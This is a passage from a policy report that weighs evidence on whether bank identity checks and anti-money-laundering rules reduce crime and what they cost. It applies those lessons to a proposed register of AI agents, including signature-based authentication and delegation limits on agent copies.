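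It is unclear why the number of cases rose. Fracassi and colleagues suggest that better rules may help banks and police find more laundering, or that governments may enforce existing laws harder while FATF is watching. A government that wants a good rating could also add laundering charges to cases it is already prosecuting, which would produce more laundering cases without catching more criminals. Judge and Kashyap observe that FATF, in its 2016 report on the United States, praised law enforcement partly for the number of laundering charges it brought. They also cite the legal scholar Tino Cuellar, who showed that American prosecutors in the 1990s often added laundering charges to low-level drug cases, which lengthened the sentences.

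### Why no measured effect is not the same as no effect

Fracassi and colleagues caution that, for the crimes where they detected no change, the data are too noisy to rule one out. For corruption cases, the published figures are compatible with anything from a fall of nearly 30% to a rise of almost 20%. The study could therefore easily have missed a fall of a quarter, which would be a major success for a policy.

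Crime statistics can also hide a policy's success. If the rules deter some fraudsters and help the police detect a larger share of the remaining frauds, the number of recorded cases may not change. Drug prices and overdoses avoid this problem because they don't depend on what the police find. But the drug-price data cover only western Europe, where most countries already had well-developed rules.

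Four years may be too short to see an effect, because a government has to pass a law and banks have to apply it before criminals have any reason to change their habits. Crime may also move to a country with weaker controls. That would hide some of the worldwide failure, because the evaluated country would look better while its neighbours got worse. If some of those neighbours were in the comparison group, the evaluation would look even more effective.

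Fracassi and colleagues also measured only what a push towards stricter rules adds, because the comparison countries had anti-money-laundering rules too and were just not under inspection. Their study doesn't show what would happen if banks stopped checking identities altogether, and a country introducing its first rules might see larger effects.

The fall in trade grows to about 10% by the fourth year. It is smaller where the trading partner already has stricter rules, and is estimated to disappear when the partner scores about 1.3 points higher. Investment is 16% higher by the third year, perhaps because investors value a cleaner financial system. But the evaluated countries were already diverging from their matches before the evaluation should have had any effect. Between the second and the first year before an evaluation, their trade rose by about 3% relative to the matched countries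 and their investment fell by about 7%. Those changes are nearly as large as the headline results, so the direction of the later changes is more believable than their exact size.

### Colombia's drug deposits

*Drug money and bank lending* (Slutzky, Villamizar-Villegas and Williams, 2026) provides much more direct evidence that criminals respond. It examines a 2008 rule that made every Colombian bank build a system for knowing its customers, checking them against international lists and reporting suspicious transactions. Earlier rules of this kind had achieved little. The regulator had urged banks to adopt "know your customer" procedures in 1996, but in 2005 the authorities received only 36 reports of possible laundering.

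Bank statistics don't show which deposits are drug money, so the study used the amount of cocaine that authorities confiscated in each municipality between 1999 and 2007 as a stand-in. It then compared bank deposits in municipalities where more and less cocaine was confiscated, before and after the rule.

In the working-paper version, Slutzky and colleagues found that deposits grew more slowly in the drug municipalities once the rule was in force. Growth was 1.2 percentage points lower for each additional standard deviation of exposure to the drug trade. Average growth before the rule was 9.5%.

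The rule had little effect for about 18 months, until it was enforced. Deposits began to lag in early 2010, by which time the banks had their systems running and prosecutors were receiving far more laundering cases.

Deposits may have grown more slowly only because traffickers had begun using banks in other towns. To check, Slutzky and colleagues looked at a later stage of laundering, when criminals move money abroad to hide where it came from. If traffickers had merely changed towns, this flow should have continued. Instead, Colombians' holdings in five places with a high laundering risk, including Switzerland and Jersey, fell by about 37% relative to their holdings elsewhere. This is good evidence that traffickers did not simply move their money to other Colombian banks, but they may have kept more of it in cash, property or goods. Foreign governments were also putting pressure on Swiss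 banks in those years, which may account for part of the fall.

Cocaine production did not fall. Slutzky and colleagues saw no discernible effect from Colombia's efforts against drug production and trafficking, and they cite a UN estimate that potential cocaine output rose by 31% in 2017. The number of Colombia's 32 departments that were free of coca fell from eight in 2008 to three by the time of that UN survey. These figures show that drug money can leave the banks while the drug trade continues, but they don't prove that the banking rule failed to restrain the trade, because many other things affect how much coca farmers grow.

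The rule also hurt people who had nothing to do with drugs. Banks that relied on deposits from drug regions had less to lend, and they cut lending in municipalities with little or no trafficking. Sales at small firms that borrowed from those banks fell by 9.3% more, and their financial debt by 24.3% more, for each standard deviation of exposure through their lenders. For the published version, the researchers added satellite measurements of light at night and concluded that the lost activity had not just moved to other firms or into the informal economy. The damage to honest borrowers is further evidence that the rule worked, since the banks would not have run short of money if the traffickers' deposits had stayed.

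### Money that moves elsewhere

In *Dark Banking?*, Aldama-Navarrete found that cartel activity in Mexico increases local bank deposits. After voters elected a government that promised law and order, money flowed into American bank branches along the border. Tougher enforcement appears to have led traffickers to move their money to banks in another country.

Launderers can also move from banking to other parts of the economy. Colella, Maskus and Peri found that when offshore financial centres tighten their rules, illicit funds often resurface at home in real estate and small front companies, according to *When Offshore Money Comes Home*, a summary by the research institute RFBerlin. They recommend coordinating rules across borders and sectors, because tighter rules offshore do not reduce laundering overall.

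Some people avoid a rule by staying below the limit at which it applies. Sharman recounts that researchers have found suspiciously many cryptocurrency trades just under the amounts that trigger reporting. A team that searched a Danish bank's transactions for the same pattern found no sign of it. The bank might have had no launderers among its customers, or they might not have known its thresholds or not have sized their deposits to avoid them.

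These findings make it hard to defend setting displacement (D) to zero for crime in the formula for judging an agent register. They don't show how large D is, because nobody has measured both how much money left the banks and how much reappeared elsewhere.

### Who has to prove what

Nazzari and Reuter conclude that the system has failed. Sharman calls their tone "guarded pessimism", since they accept that poor evidence makes any verdict tentative and that the rules seem to help American police fight other crimes. FATF's vice-president, Jeremy Weil, disputed their conclusion at the Bahamas conference in January 2025. He called the system a work in progress and said the new round of evaluations would put more emphasis on effectiveness. Another objection there was that the rules can't be judged so sweepingly, because nobody knows what the world would look like without them.

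The debate over whether anti-money-laundering rules reduce crime has changed little in twenty years. Levi and Reuter wrote in *Money Laundering* (2006) that the available data "weakly suggest" no major effect on crime. In 2018, Levi, Reuter and Terence Halliday argued that the question could not be settled without better data. Pol quotes their complaint that FATF's evaluations bear little resemblance to evaluation as social scientists understand it, which tests whether a policy achieves its goals. The data have not improved much since. According to The Regulatory Review, the GAO found that the effectiveness of American agencies' joint work against illicit finance is unknown, because the agencies have no overall goal and do not collect the information needed to judge it.

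Weil's critics and supporters are each partly right. Enforcement does lead to more detected laundering, and in Colombia it drove drug money out of the banks. No one has shown whether it has reduced drug trafficking, fraud or corruption, and the low interdiction rate isn't enough to tell. But after 35 years and hundreds of billions of dollars in costs, it is fair to count the lack of good evidence against those who keep asking for more of the same.

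A government that proposes to register AI agents has a weaker case than FATF, which can argue that dismantling an existing system would be dangerous. The government can reasonably cite the bank studies as evidence that enforced identity checks help investigators and make a checked channel less attractive to criminals, but not as evidence that there will be fewer scams. The studies can't help predict the effect on honest mistakes, because they deal only with criminals.

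## What identity checks cost and whom they shut out

Bank identity checks have a doubtful effect on crime, and they are expensive. Estimates of what they cost each year in the United States alone run from about $5 billion to more than $45 billion. Banks save money by turning away customers who are expensive to check, many of whom have done nothing wrong.

### What a bank pays for

GAO's *Bank Secrecy Act* (2020) has the most detailed breakdown of compliance costs. GAO audited what 11 American banks and credit unions spent in 2018, too few to represent the industry, but it priced each requirement separately. On average, 29% of the direct cost went on checking customers, 28% on reports to the government, 18% on internal controls, audits and training, and 17% on software and outside vendors. Record-keeping and searches for investigators made up most of the rest.

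Most of the cost of checking a new customer is staff time. An employee needed about half an hour for a personal account and more than an hour for a business account, where the bank often has to identify the beneficial owners. The average cost was $15 per new account, ranging from $5 to $44. GAO counted the bank's time but not the customer's. If the customer also loses half an hour, and values it at $20 an hour, the average rises to $25.

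Monitoring is expensive because most alerts do not result in a report. One community bank reviewed about 7,000 alerts in a year, investigated 60 of them and reported nine. Each report cost the bank about $4,100.

Some compliance tasks take about the same effort no matter how few customers a bank has. In 2018 the US Treasury's financial crime unit, FinCEN, sent banks 28 lists of suspects to look for in their records. Most banks used software and finished a list within an hour. The smallest credit union searched by hand. At eight hours a list, the work took 224 hours that year and used almost a third of its compliance budget. Compliance cost the three smallest institutions about 2% of their operating expenses, compared with 0.6% for the three largest.

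### Who produced the totals

GAO also reviewed seven earlier cost studies and concluded that their results were not comparable. Two came from companies that sell compliance tools, LexisNexis Risk Solutions and Refinitiv. RSM, an audit and consulting firm, ran another. The Bank Policy Institute, which represents large banks, surveyed 14 of them, and a credit union association commissioned a study of its own sector. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, estimated costs from official figures on paperwork. State regulators and the Federal Reserve conducted the only official study, a survey of 611 community banks.

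The table shows some of these results, GAO's own figures and two later LexisNexis totals that Judge and Kashyap cite.

| Annual cost | What it covers | Who produced it |
|---|---|---|
| $274 billion | Financial institutions worldwide, 2022 | LexisNexis (vendor) |
| More than $45 billion | US banks, 2022 | LexisNexis (vendor) |
| $93 million each | 139 globally active US institutions, customer checks only | Refinitiv (vendor) |
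| $600 million each, at the median | US banks with at least $500 billion in assets | Bank Policy Institute (industry) |
| $4.7–7.9 billion | US financial institutions, 13 requirements | Heritage Foundation (think tank) |
| $1.2 billion | All US community banks | State regulators and Federal Reserve (official) |
| $14,000 to $21 million each | 11 US banks and credit unions | GAO (official) |

The most quoted totals for compliance costs come from LexisNexis, which sells compliance products and so benefits when the burden looks huge and growing. Its numbers may still be right, but these totals have no official equivalent. They also cover more than identity checks, because LexisNexis asks about "financial crime compliance" in general.

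Better data may be coming, though slowly. Orrick's *Treasury requests comment on proposed voluntary survey of BSA/AML compliance costs* (2026) reports that the US Treasury proposed its own survey of compliance costs in April 2026. The survey would start with money services businesses, such as money transfer firms and currency exchanges, and reach them through their trade associations. Answering would be voluntary, and the Treasury has said that the results may support deregulation, so the firms most unhappy with the rules will have the most reason to reply.

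### Small banks retreat and large banks expand

A cost that doesn't grow with the number of customers favors whoever has the most. In *The Weight of Compliance*, Ağca, Slutzky and Zeume (2026) looked for this effect after American enforcement became much harsher in late 2012. That November, a regional bank, First Bank of Delaware, lost its charter, and in December HSBC agreed to pay $1.9 billion. Because stricter enforcement should cost banks most in places with a lot of drug money, Ağca and colleagues compared counties that the White House had designated as drug-trafficking areas with other counties, before and after the change.

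Small banks reduced their branches and deposits in the drug-trafficking counties, relative to other counties, while large banks expanded. The total number of branches changed similarly in both sets of counties. Large banks made 14% more loans to small firms under a federal community-lending law, but total lending under that law did not change measurably, so lending moved from small banks to large ones.

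Compared with other counties, the drug-trafficking counties gained small businesses, and their house prices rose. Ağca and colleagues suggest that the small banks that retreated may have been the weaker lenders. In Colombia, however, Slutzky and colleagues found that small firms cut jobs when their banks had less to lend. Neither team measured what customers lose when they have fewer banks to choose from.

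The link to compliance costs is plausible but indirect. The cost survey that Ağca and colleagues used begins in 2015 and covers all regulation, so it can't show that anti-money-laundering costs jumped in 2012. They also cite LexisNexis as reporting average costs of 0.83% of assets at small banks and 0.08% at large ones, but GAO's summary of the same LexisNexis survey gives these figures as the tops of ranges that start at 0.06% and 0.01%. The two smallest credit unions in GAO's own audit each spent 0.06%.

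### How much crime the rules must prevent to pay for themselves

Pol's figures of $300 billion in yearly costs and $3 billion recovered leave a gap of $297 billion. The rules break even if they prevent at least that much harm. As a share of crime:

share of crime to prevent = (cost − money recovered) ÷ (criminal proceeds × harm per dollar of proceeds)

If criminals make $3 trillion a year and each dollar corresponds to a dollar of harm, the rules must prevent about 10% of crime (297 ÷ 3,000) to break even. If each dollar corresponds to three dollars of harm, they must prevent about 3%.

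(Strictly, the $3 trillion is what criminals make with the rules in place. Without them the total would be $3.297 trillion in the first case, so the rules would need to have cut it by 9%.)

Nobody knows the right figure for harm. A fraudster who steals $1,000 costs the victim at least $1,000, plus the distress. A drug buyer pays willingly, and the harm comes from addiction and violence, which could cost society more or less than the price of the drugs. A human trafficker's income is a very poor measure of what the victims suffer.

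The cost is uncertain too. It should include only spending that would stop without the rules, and banks would still watch for fraud and enforce sanctions. Mondaq's *FinCEN Issues Request for Information on AML Compliance Costs* lists draft survey questions in which FinCEN asks firms to separate out some of these overlaps. The next table shows the result if only half of the $300 billion is due to the rules.

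| Yearly cost due to the rules | $0.50 of harm per dollar | $1 of harm per dollar | $3 of harm per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| $300 billion | 19.8% | 9.9% | 3.3% |
| $150 billion | 9.8% | 4.9% | 1.6% |

These are modest targets, but the existing research is too imprecise to show whether the rules meet them. The study of FATF evaluations could have missed a fall in corruption of more than a quarter. Ağca and colleagues found no evidence that tougher enforcement changed local crime, but drug money in one county may finance crime in another. The rules may therefore be worth their cost, or they may waste most of the money spent on them. The calculation also leaves out the trade that countries seem to lose after a FATF evaluation and the harm to people who can't get an account.

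### Why banks drop whole groups of customers

The U.S. Treasury's *FACT SHEET* (2023) defines de-risking as ending or restricting business with broad categories of customers instead of managing the risk that each one poses. This can be rational even for a bank that has nothing against the customers.

Suppose a bank has 100 money transfer firms as customers. Each brings in $2,000 a year and costs $1,500 to monitor, so together they earn the bank $50,000. Each year there is a 2% chance that one of them launders money and the bank pays a $5 million fine, an expected loss of $100,000. The bank would like to drop only the bad firm, but if a thorough investigation costs another $1,000 per firm, investigating all of them would cost twice the profit. No regulator pays the bank for keeping an honest firm, so it closes all 100 accounts.

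The numbers are invented, but banks describe their reasoning similarly. One of the 11 banks in GAO's audit said money services businesses don't generally bring in enough to cover the cost of monitoring them. At least six of the 11 refused to open accounts for such businesses. A bank could charge higher fees instead, as one credit union did, but the other ten charged nothing extra for compliance.

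Surveys show that account closures are common. In GAO's *Bank Secrecy Act* (2019), 40 of the 86 responding banks that served money transfer firms had closed at least one such account for money-laundering reasons between 2014 and 2016. GAO also estimated that 80% of banks along the Mexican border, plus or minus 11 points, had closed accounts because of money-laundering risk. These surveys count banks, so they don't show how many customers lost their accounts or how many found another bank. Some closures were justified, since a common reason was that the customer had not provided information the bank needed.

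In 2023 the Treasury published a strategy on de-risking that, according to Davis Polk's *Treasury Department publishes its first de-risking strategy*, concentrated on three groups of customers:

- small and medium-sized money services businesses, which include the firms that many migrants use to send money home
- charities working in high-risk countries
- foreign banks that make few payments through their American "correspondent" bank, which holds an account for them so that they can pay in dollars

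When a foreign bank loses its correspondent account, its customers can lose access to dollar payments, although no American bank ever assessed them. Migrants face a similar risk, because a bank may stop handling transfers to a whole country.

The Treasury concluded that profitability was the main reason for de-risking. Banks had also told it that they were unsure what regulators expected of them. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Report Offers Weak Insight on Causation* calls the profitability explanation arguably circular, since the customers banks drop are unprofitable largely because of the checks that the rules require. This objection seems right, although the Treasury had moved some way towards it. Just Security's *Treasury Is Taking a More Proactive Approach to Bank De-Risking* notes that the Treasury used to blame market forces that had little to do with government policy.

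By 2026 the government was trying to change the incentives. In April, FinCEN (2026) proposed letting financial institutions concentrate their resources on higher-risk activity. The proposal would also narrow banks' exposure to penalties, according to BakerHostetler's *FinCEN’s Proposed AML Regime Changes Focus on Results Not Paper*. In the example above, halving the expected fine would let the bank break even on the 100 firms. But a bank could also respond to the focus on high risk by dropping its high-risk customers.

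### Three aims that conflict

Judge and Kashyap describe a "trilemma" between stopping money laundering, protecting civil liberties and giving everyone access to financial services. Giving up any one of these makes the other two easier. If the government could see every payment, banks could accept almost anybody and investigators would still have plenty of information, but nobody would have financial privacy. If banks served only people who were easy to verify, they could ask fewer questions and still keep out many criminals, but many honest people would have no account. Cash preserves privacy and access but weakens enforcement, and it works only for amounts people can carry and hand over in person.

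Reporting rules can become more intrusive without anyone deciding to change them. Congress set the $10,000 threshold for reporting cash transactions in 1970 and has never raised it, so inflation has brought many more ordinary payments under the rule. The Supreme Court upheld the system in the 1970s, when bank records revealed much less about a person's life than they do now.

Judge and Kashyap think governments could improve the present system considerably before having to sacrifice any of the three aims. Where several rules would work equally well, they would choose the one that least harms access and civil liberties. By that test, a spending cap is often better for AI agents than an identity check, because it doesn't require anyone's name.

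### Who would pay for an agent register

Nobody has measured these costs for agents, but the bank figures suggest their scale. Suppose each registration costs $15, the average for a new bank account in GAO's audit. If every running copy needs its own check, the Lisbon agent and its five copies cost $90 to register, all to buy a €300 ticket. If the register checks the operator once, the fee is $15 however many trips the agent books. The provider would probably pass the charge on to users in either case. A charge per copy would also discourage splitting work among copies, even when splitting it saves the user money.

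Annual duties would burden small developers most. Nine of GAO's 11 institutions paid outside auditors an average of about $14,000, while the two largest spent roughly $400,000 and $600,000 on testing by their own staff. If agent providers faced similar bills, a developer with 200 customers would pay $70 per customer, while a company with ten million would pay at most 6 cents.

Identity rules suit open-source projects even less well. Someone who publishes an agent's code for free has no customers to charge, and usually can't see who is running the code or switch it off. If the law made publishers answerable for every copy, many volunteers would stop publishing, while criminals would keep the copies they had already downloaded. Putting the duty on whoever runs the agent makes more sense, but a traveller running a free model on a laptop would then be a regulated operator, with the same forms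 to fill in as a travel company.

Some users would fail the check through no fault of their own. A refugee may have no passport, and a foreign student may have one that the register's software can't verify. One bank in GAO's audit decided against opening a branch near a university because monitoring the international students would have cost too much. A person whom the register rejects could still book the flight on the airline's website, but that is little help to someone who uses an agent because a disability, for example, makes websites hard to use.

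### What a register reveals

A list of companies that operate agents reveals hardly anything about people's private lives, but a register that links each running copy to a user reveals much more, especially when combined with activity logs. If the Lisbon agent shows the same identifier to an airline, a pharmacy and a dating site, the three can combine their records without learning the traveller's name. The agent could use a different identifier for each service, with a trusted intermediary holding the key that connects them. But a government looking for its critics could demand the key, and a thief could steal it.

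In 2020 reporters obtained more than 2,500 leaked FinCEN documents, most of them reports of suspicious activity. These reports record a bank's suspicions, so a leak can damage people who have done nothing illegal. Agent logs could expose people in the same way if they recorded every search and purchase that people delegated to their agents.

### Why platforms might accept only the big providers

An airline deciding whether to admit unfamiliar agents faces much the same calculation as the bank with its money transfer firms. It earns a few euros on a ticket, but a malfunctioning or criminal agent could cost it thousands. Assessing a small developer may also take as long as assessing a large provider, and let in 200 users rather than millions.

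An airline also loses less by turning away an agent than a bank loses by closing an account, because the bank loses the customer, while the traveller may still buy the same ticket in person. Platforms that offer their own agents would have a further reason to keep out competitors' agents. The US bill tries to prevent this with a duty of equal access.

The American evidence suggests that users might not notice much at first. When small banks cut back their lending, large banks took it over, and a few large agent providers could similarly book flights well. But those providers could later raise prices or favour particular airlines, and a newcomer would have to persuade every platform to let it in before it could compete.

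If all services consult the same register, mistakenly cancelling an agent's registration also shuts it out everywhere. Judge and Kashyap point out that when each bank makes its own decisions, a person whom one bank wrongly rejects has a fair chance at the next.

### Designs that limit the damage

A threshold could exempt agents that pose little risk, such as those that only search for information or can't spend more than €100. Most hobby projects would then not need to register. But agents make it easy to split transactions to stay below the threshold. A scammer could divide a €10,000 purchase among 100 copies of an agent. American banks deal with splitting by adding up the cash a person deposits or withdraws in a day, but this only works if they know it is the same person. A register that exempted small operators would often lack that information. A spending limit per payment card or bank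 account would partly solve the problem, because the bank already knows its customer. The law should also adjust the threshold for inflation, which the American cash rule does not do.

Free basic registration would spare students, volunteers and small firms the fee, but someone would still have to pay for the checks. At $15 each, checking a million operators every year would cost $15 million. For comparison, FinCEN's whole budget in 2022 was under $200 million. A government could afford the checks, but governments have tended to leave such bills to industry. The greater drawback is weaker security, because scammers could also register for free, as often as the checks allowed. If the register saved money by checking less, it would fill up with names that couldn't be traced to anyone.

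Requiring services and registers to explain why they refused an agent would help the people affected. Bank customers who lose their accounts often get little or no explanation, which makes an appeal almost impossible. But explanations take staff time, and criminals can learn from a precise one what to change before trying again. A workable compromise is to name the general problem, such as an expired certificate or an unverified address, and let the operator appeal to a person who can see the full file. Operators under investigation for fraud would get less detail, and some honest ones among them would wait longer to clear their names.

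## Checking that a registered identity leads to a real, reachable person

A register of agents is useful only if its entries lead to real people who control the agents and answer when contacted. The formula for judging a register combines these conditions into one number, R. The invented example sets R at 0.95 in the row for honest mistakes, which is probably too high. Suppose 95% of entries are up to date, 95% of those name a real person, 90% of those people control the agent, and 80% of them answer. R is then 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.9 × 0.8, or about 0.65, and the harm avoided in that row falls from 6.8% to 4.7% of all harm.

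Nobody has measured these percentages for agents. But governments have spent decades trying to attach real names to companies and phone numbers, and researchers have tested some of the results.

### Asking 3,773 firms for an anonymous company

Findley, Nielson and Sharman's *Global Shell Games* reports the best field test of identity rules so far, which examined how easily a stranger could get a shell company. Such a company has no business of its own but can hold a bank account and own property. FATF's rules require that the authorities be able to find a company's real owner. In practice, this depends on corporate service providers, the firms that set up companies for customers, because often nobody else asks who the customer is.

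The researchers posed as 21 invented consultants and sent 7,466 emails to 3,773 of these firms in 182 countries. Each consultant wanted to set up a company, stressed confidentiality and asked about price. Nearly all also asked which identity documents the firm would need. In the baseline email, the consultant came from a rich country with little corruption, such as Denmark. Other versions made the consultant look riskier, offered extra money for confidentiality or mentioned the law. The researchers assigned the versions to firms at random, so they could attribute clear differences in the replies to the wording.

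Of the firms that replied, 22% asked for no identification. Roughly another 26% asked for something weaker than the standard, which was a certified copy of a photo ID such as a passport.

Tax havens did much better than rich countries. On average, a customer would have to approach about 25 firms in tax havens before one offered a company without any ID, compared with 12 in developing countries and about eight in rich countries. American firms were among the worst. In the separate American sample, 41.5% of the firms that replied asked for no ID, compared with 16.5% in the international sample, and only ten replies met the full standard. Allred, Findley and colleagues also found in *Anonymous shell companies* that firms in rich countries complied less, though this was largely the same team.

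Poorer countries outperformed richer ones, so cost doesn't explain the difference. Findley and colleagues attribute it to rich countries' unwillingness to enforce the rules. Several places that regulate corporate service providers had near-perfect records, while the United States did not even license them.

The firms also paid little attention to risk. A consultant from a country such as Uzbekistan who worked in government procurement was an obvious corruption risk, but needed about as many approaches (11.3) as the low-risk customer from Denmark (11.5). A customer with signs of links to terrorist financing needed 18.5 approaches.

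When emails to American firms mentioned that the Internal Revenue Service enforces disclosure, the share that led to an offer without ID fell from 11.1% to 7.6%. Requests for certified ID stayed at 0.36%, while the share of emails that got no answer rose from 73% to 80%. The firms seem to have avoided the customer instead of identifying him, much as banks do when they drop risky clients.

Offering extra money had mixed results. Outside the United States, it reduced requests for certified ID from 18.9% of emails to 14.2%. But offers to proceed without any ID also fell, from 8.7% to 6.0%, though that drop could be due to chance. The experiment therefore only partly supports the researchers' conclusion that firms can be bribed.

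Caution does not explain most of the silence. When the researchers wrote again to firms that had never replied, asking only whether they were still in business, more than 90% ignored that message too.

The experiment has two important limits. The researchers collected offers but never bought a company, so some firms might have asked for ID before completing the sale. A firm also passed the test by asking for a passport copy, and the researchers didn't test whether it would notice that the passport was forged or belonged to somebody else.

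### Ten years of new rules

The researchers repeated the experiment in 2020–21, after many countries had tightened their laws. *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) reports the outcomes as shares of all emails. The table shows them as shares of replies.

| Reply | 2010–11 | 2020–21 |
|---|---|---|
| Offered a company with no ID | 22% | 26% |
| Asked for some ID, but not a certified copy | 26% | 23% |
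| Asked for a certified copy | 25% | 14% |
| Refused | 27% | 37% |

The average number of approaches needed to get an anonymous company fell from 11 to 10. Findley and colleagues consider the comparison tentative because the list of firms had changed. Refusals rose, but that isn't clear evidence of progress, because in the first round firms refused harmless customers about as often as suspicious ones.

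The 2022 paper also compares each country's laws in 2010 with how its firms behaved. Findley and colleagues call the relationship "relatively strong", but the laws account for only 17% of the variation between countries. A government that wants to know whether its agent register checks identities would learn more by submitting test applications than by reading the statute.

### The British register before and after checks

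For years the UK required companies to declare who owned them without asking for proof. The register at Companies House, the British registrar of companies, included a Mr Jesus Christ, resident in Heaven. Spotlight on Corruption's *Fixing Companies House’s identity crisis demands strong enforcement* (2026) reports that Darth Vader was also listed as a director. People still relied on the register and searched it 16 billion times in 2025.

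Since November 18, 2025, new directors have had to verify their identity before forming a company. Existing directors had 12 months from that date to do so. Both groups can use the government's online login or an authorised corporate service provider, a supervised firm of the kind that did badly in the experiment.

About 90% of live companies had complied after a year, according to Companies House's *Identity verification is making the UK's company register more trustworthy* (2026). The registrar had verified more than 12 million appointments, and the checks had led to over 75,000 corrections of personal data and revealed 14,000 inaccurate addresses for people who control companies. *Companies House starts targeted enforcement as identity checks reach 12 million appointments* (Salvador, 2026) reports that, as of November 11, 88.1% of companies had met the requirements and 11.4% were on their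 way to compliance or enforcement. The remaining 0.5% is roughly 27,000 of the UK's 5.5 million companies.

These figures show that a register can check millions of people in a year and that the checks improve its data, but not whether fraud has fallen. Most directors are honest, so a register can reach 90% compliance without verifying many of the people the checks were meant to catch.

A company can't file its annual statement until every director has verified their identity, so a director who doesn't exist should eventually make the filing late. Shareflo's *Extent of UK Director fraud could be greater than previously thought* looked for this among more than three million active private companies. By September 19, 2026, it had found 33,675, about 1%, that were well overdue, had not been similarly late a year before, and had at least one director with no sign of verification. Shareflo is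 a commercial firm, and its figure surely includes some companies that were abandoned or whose directors forgot to verify, but investigators could start with the companies it found.

Enforcement has been slower. Spotlight on Corruption reports that by May 2026, Companies House had sent 983,000 warning letters and 183,000 controlling owners were in default. The first prosecutions came in September, when a London court fined three directors (Young, 2026, *Three directors fined in first identity verification prosecutions*). Companies House says it has also imposed financial penalties and referred cases that led to disqualifications. As of June, the government had set no date for covering limited partnerships or companies that act as directors of other companies.

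### Verified but out of reach

Checking a director's passport establishes that the director is a real person, but somebody else may still run the company. According to Biometric Update's *Mandatory identity verification for UK companies goes live*, the fraud expert Graham Barrow told The Times that people were accepting just £500 to become "ghost directors". He had already seen a significant increase in British people fronting companies controlled from overseas. Verification may have increased the demand for such people, because an invented name no longer works.

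The real director may also live where the authorities can't reach him. Tax Policy Associates, a British think tank, warned in May 2025 that directors abroad would probably ignore British fines and that prosecuting them would be impractical. An agent register would have the same problem with foreign operators. It could require each one to name a local representative, but that representative might be another front person unless he or she can stop the agent and is liable for what it does.

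Accurate data in a register can also be exposed or altered. In March 2026, Tax Policy Associates reported a flaw in the Companies House website that exposed the details of five million directors and made it possible to hijack companies. An agent register would be at least as attractive a target, since a criminal who can alter an honest operator's entry doesn't need to invent an operator.

### The American law that barely started

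Congress passed the Corporate Transparency Act in 2021 to end anonymous companies in the United States. The act required most small companies to report their owners to FinCEN starting in 2024, and FinCEN expected it to cover about 32 million companies at the start. In March 2025, after a year of lawsuits, FinCEN exempted every company created in the United States, leaving only foreign companies that register to do business there.

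The law therefore provides no evidence on whether such a list reduces crime. It does show how fragile a register can be when millions of small businesses bear the burden and investigators get most of the benefit.

### Phone numbers with somebody else's name

Many countries require people to show identification when they buy a SIM card, usually to stop extortion and fraud by phone. Registering SIM cards is more like registering agents than registering company owners is, because SIM cards are cheap, easy to discard, and used in bulk.

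The GSMA, the trade association of mobile operators, reported in 2016 that it had found no empirical evidence that mandatory SIM card registration reduces crime. Its members pay for the checks, so it has a reason to be sceptical. But Mexico introduced registration in 2009 and repealed it three years later, after legislators concluded that it had not helped to prevent or investigate crimes. Few countries have introduced registration in a way that would let researchers separate its effect from other changes at the time.

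A SIM card is often registered to someone other than its user. A relative may have bought the card, a dealer may have registered a whole box under one name, or a poor person may have sold their identity. Police who trace the number then find someone who knows nothing about the fraud. The identity checks can also be very weak. In 2023 the Philippines' National Bureau of Investigation told senators that it had registered a SIM card using a picture of a monkey.

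### What the identifier names

A register of AI agents also has to link each piece of software to the person whose identity was checked. The identifier could refer to the underlying model, the product, one running copy or the operator, and an investigator would trace each of these to a different place.

| What the identifier names | Where it leads | When it is little use |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The company that trained it | Thousands of unrelated operators use the same model |
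| Product | The provider | An operator has changed the agent's instructions or tools |
| Running copy | The log of one session | Nobody kept the log, or nobody knows who ran the copy |
| Operator | Someone who can stop the agent | The operator is a front, or can't tell which copy acted |

With a register of operators, each operator can number its own copies, as a shop numbers its receipts. If the Lisbon agent malfunctions, the airline reports the operator's name and the copy's number, and the operator looks up the session.

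### What a signature proves

The agent then has to prove that it belongs to the operator it names. The usual method uses a pair of matching keys, which are very long numbers. The operator keeps the private key secret and puts the public key in the register. When the Lisbon agent contacts the airline, the airline sends it a new random number. The agent signs the number with the private key, and the airline checks the signature with the public key. An eavesdropper who records the exchange can't reuse it, because the next random number will be different.

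The airline now knows that whoever is connecting can currently use the private key. That could be the operator's agent, a thief who copied the key, or malicious software on the operator's computer. Five legitimate copies of the agent that share a key also look like a single agent.

### Tying the agent to its user

South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, propose a way to add the user and the limits of the agent's authority. They extend OpenID Connect and OAuth 2.0, existing standards that already let people log in to one website with an account from another. For the Lisbon trip it would work like this:

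1. The traveller logs in to an identity provider, which issues a credential that represents the traveller.
2. The traveller registers the agent with the same provider. The agent gets its own credential, containing its identifier and perhaps its known limitations. A company that supplies agents could do this step automatically.
3. The traveller signs a third credential, which delegates authority to the agent. It refers to the first two and states what the agent may do and when the permission expires. It can also tell services where to check whether the traveller has cancelled it.

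The airline checks all three credentials before it sells a ticket. If the third limits the price to €300, the airline can refuse to sell a €900 seat, whether the agent misunderstood its instructions or a hijacker rewrote them.

This works only if the limit is a rule that ordinary software can enforce. South and colleagues consider instructions in everyday language too ambiguous to rely on alone. They suggest that a language model translate the user's wishes into fixed rules, which the user then reviews. Fixed rules work well for limiting which websites, files or accounts an agent may use, but less well for open-ended tasks like "find somewhere nice to stay". The agent could ask for confirmation in doubtful cases, but people who get too many requests start approving them without reading them.

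The chain of credentials is only as reliable as the login it starts with. South and colleagues allow an email account to establish the user's identity, as most websites do. That is enough to let a traveller cancel a permission, but it won't help a hotel that wants compensation from someone who opened the account under a false name. If the hotel needs a legal name, somebody has to check a passport, and that check has the same problems as the company registers.

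More detailed credentials are also worse for privacy. South and colleagues suggest that the delegation credential could include a summary of the agent's goal, so that a service can direct it to the right place. In Flanagan's example, such a summary might reveal that a traveller needs a flight that suits a medical condition and gets her to a job interview without her employer finding out, almost none of which the airline needs to know. Another standard, verifiable credentials, lets the agent disclose only the facts a service needs, though South and colleagues note that renewing and cancelling credentials would take extra work.

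### Copies and sub-agents

Suppose the Lisbon agent starts five copies of itself and gives each one the traveller's credential. If each of the six finds a €300 ticket at a different airline, together they can spend €1,800. Each airline sees a valid signature and a purchase within the limit, but can't see what the others sold.

A safer design lets an agent pass on part of its authority but never more than it has. The main agent could let the copies search and keep the only permission to buy for itself. If several copies need to buy things, something has to keep a running total of their spending, and a spending limit on the traveller's card would do that.

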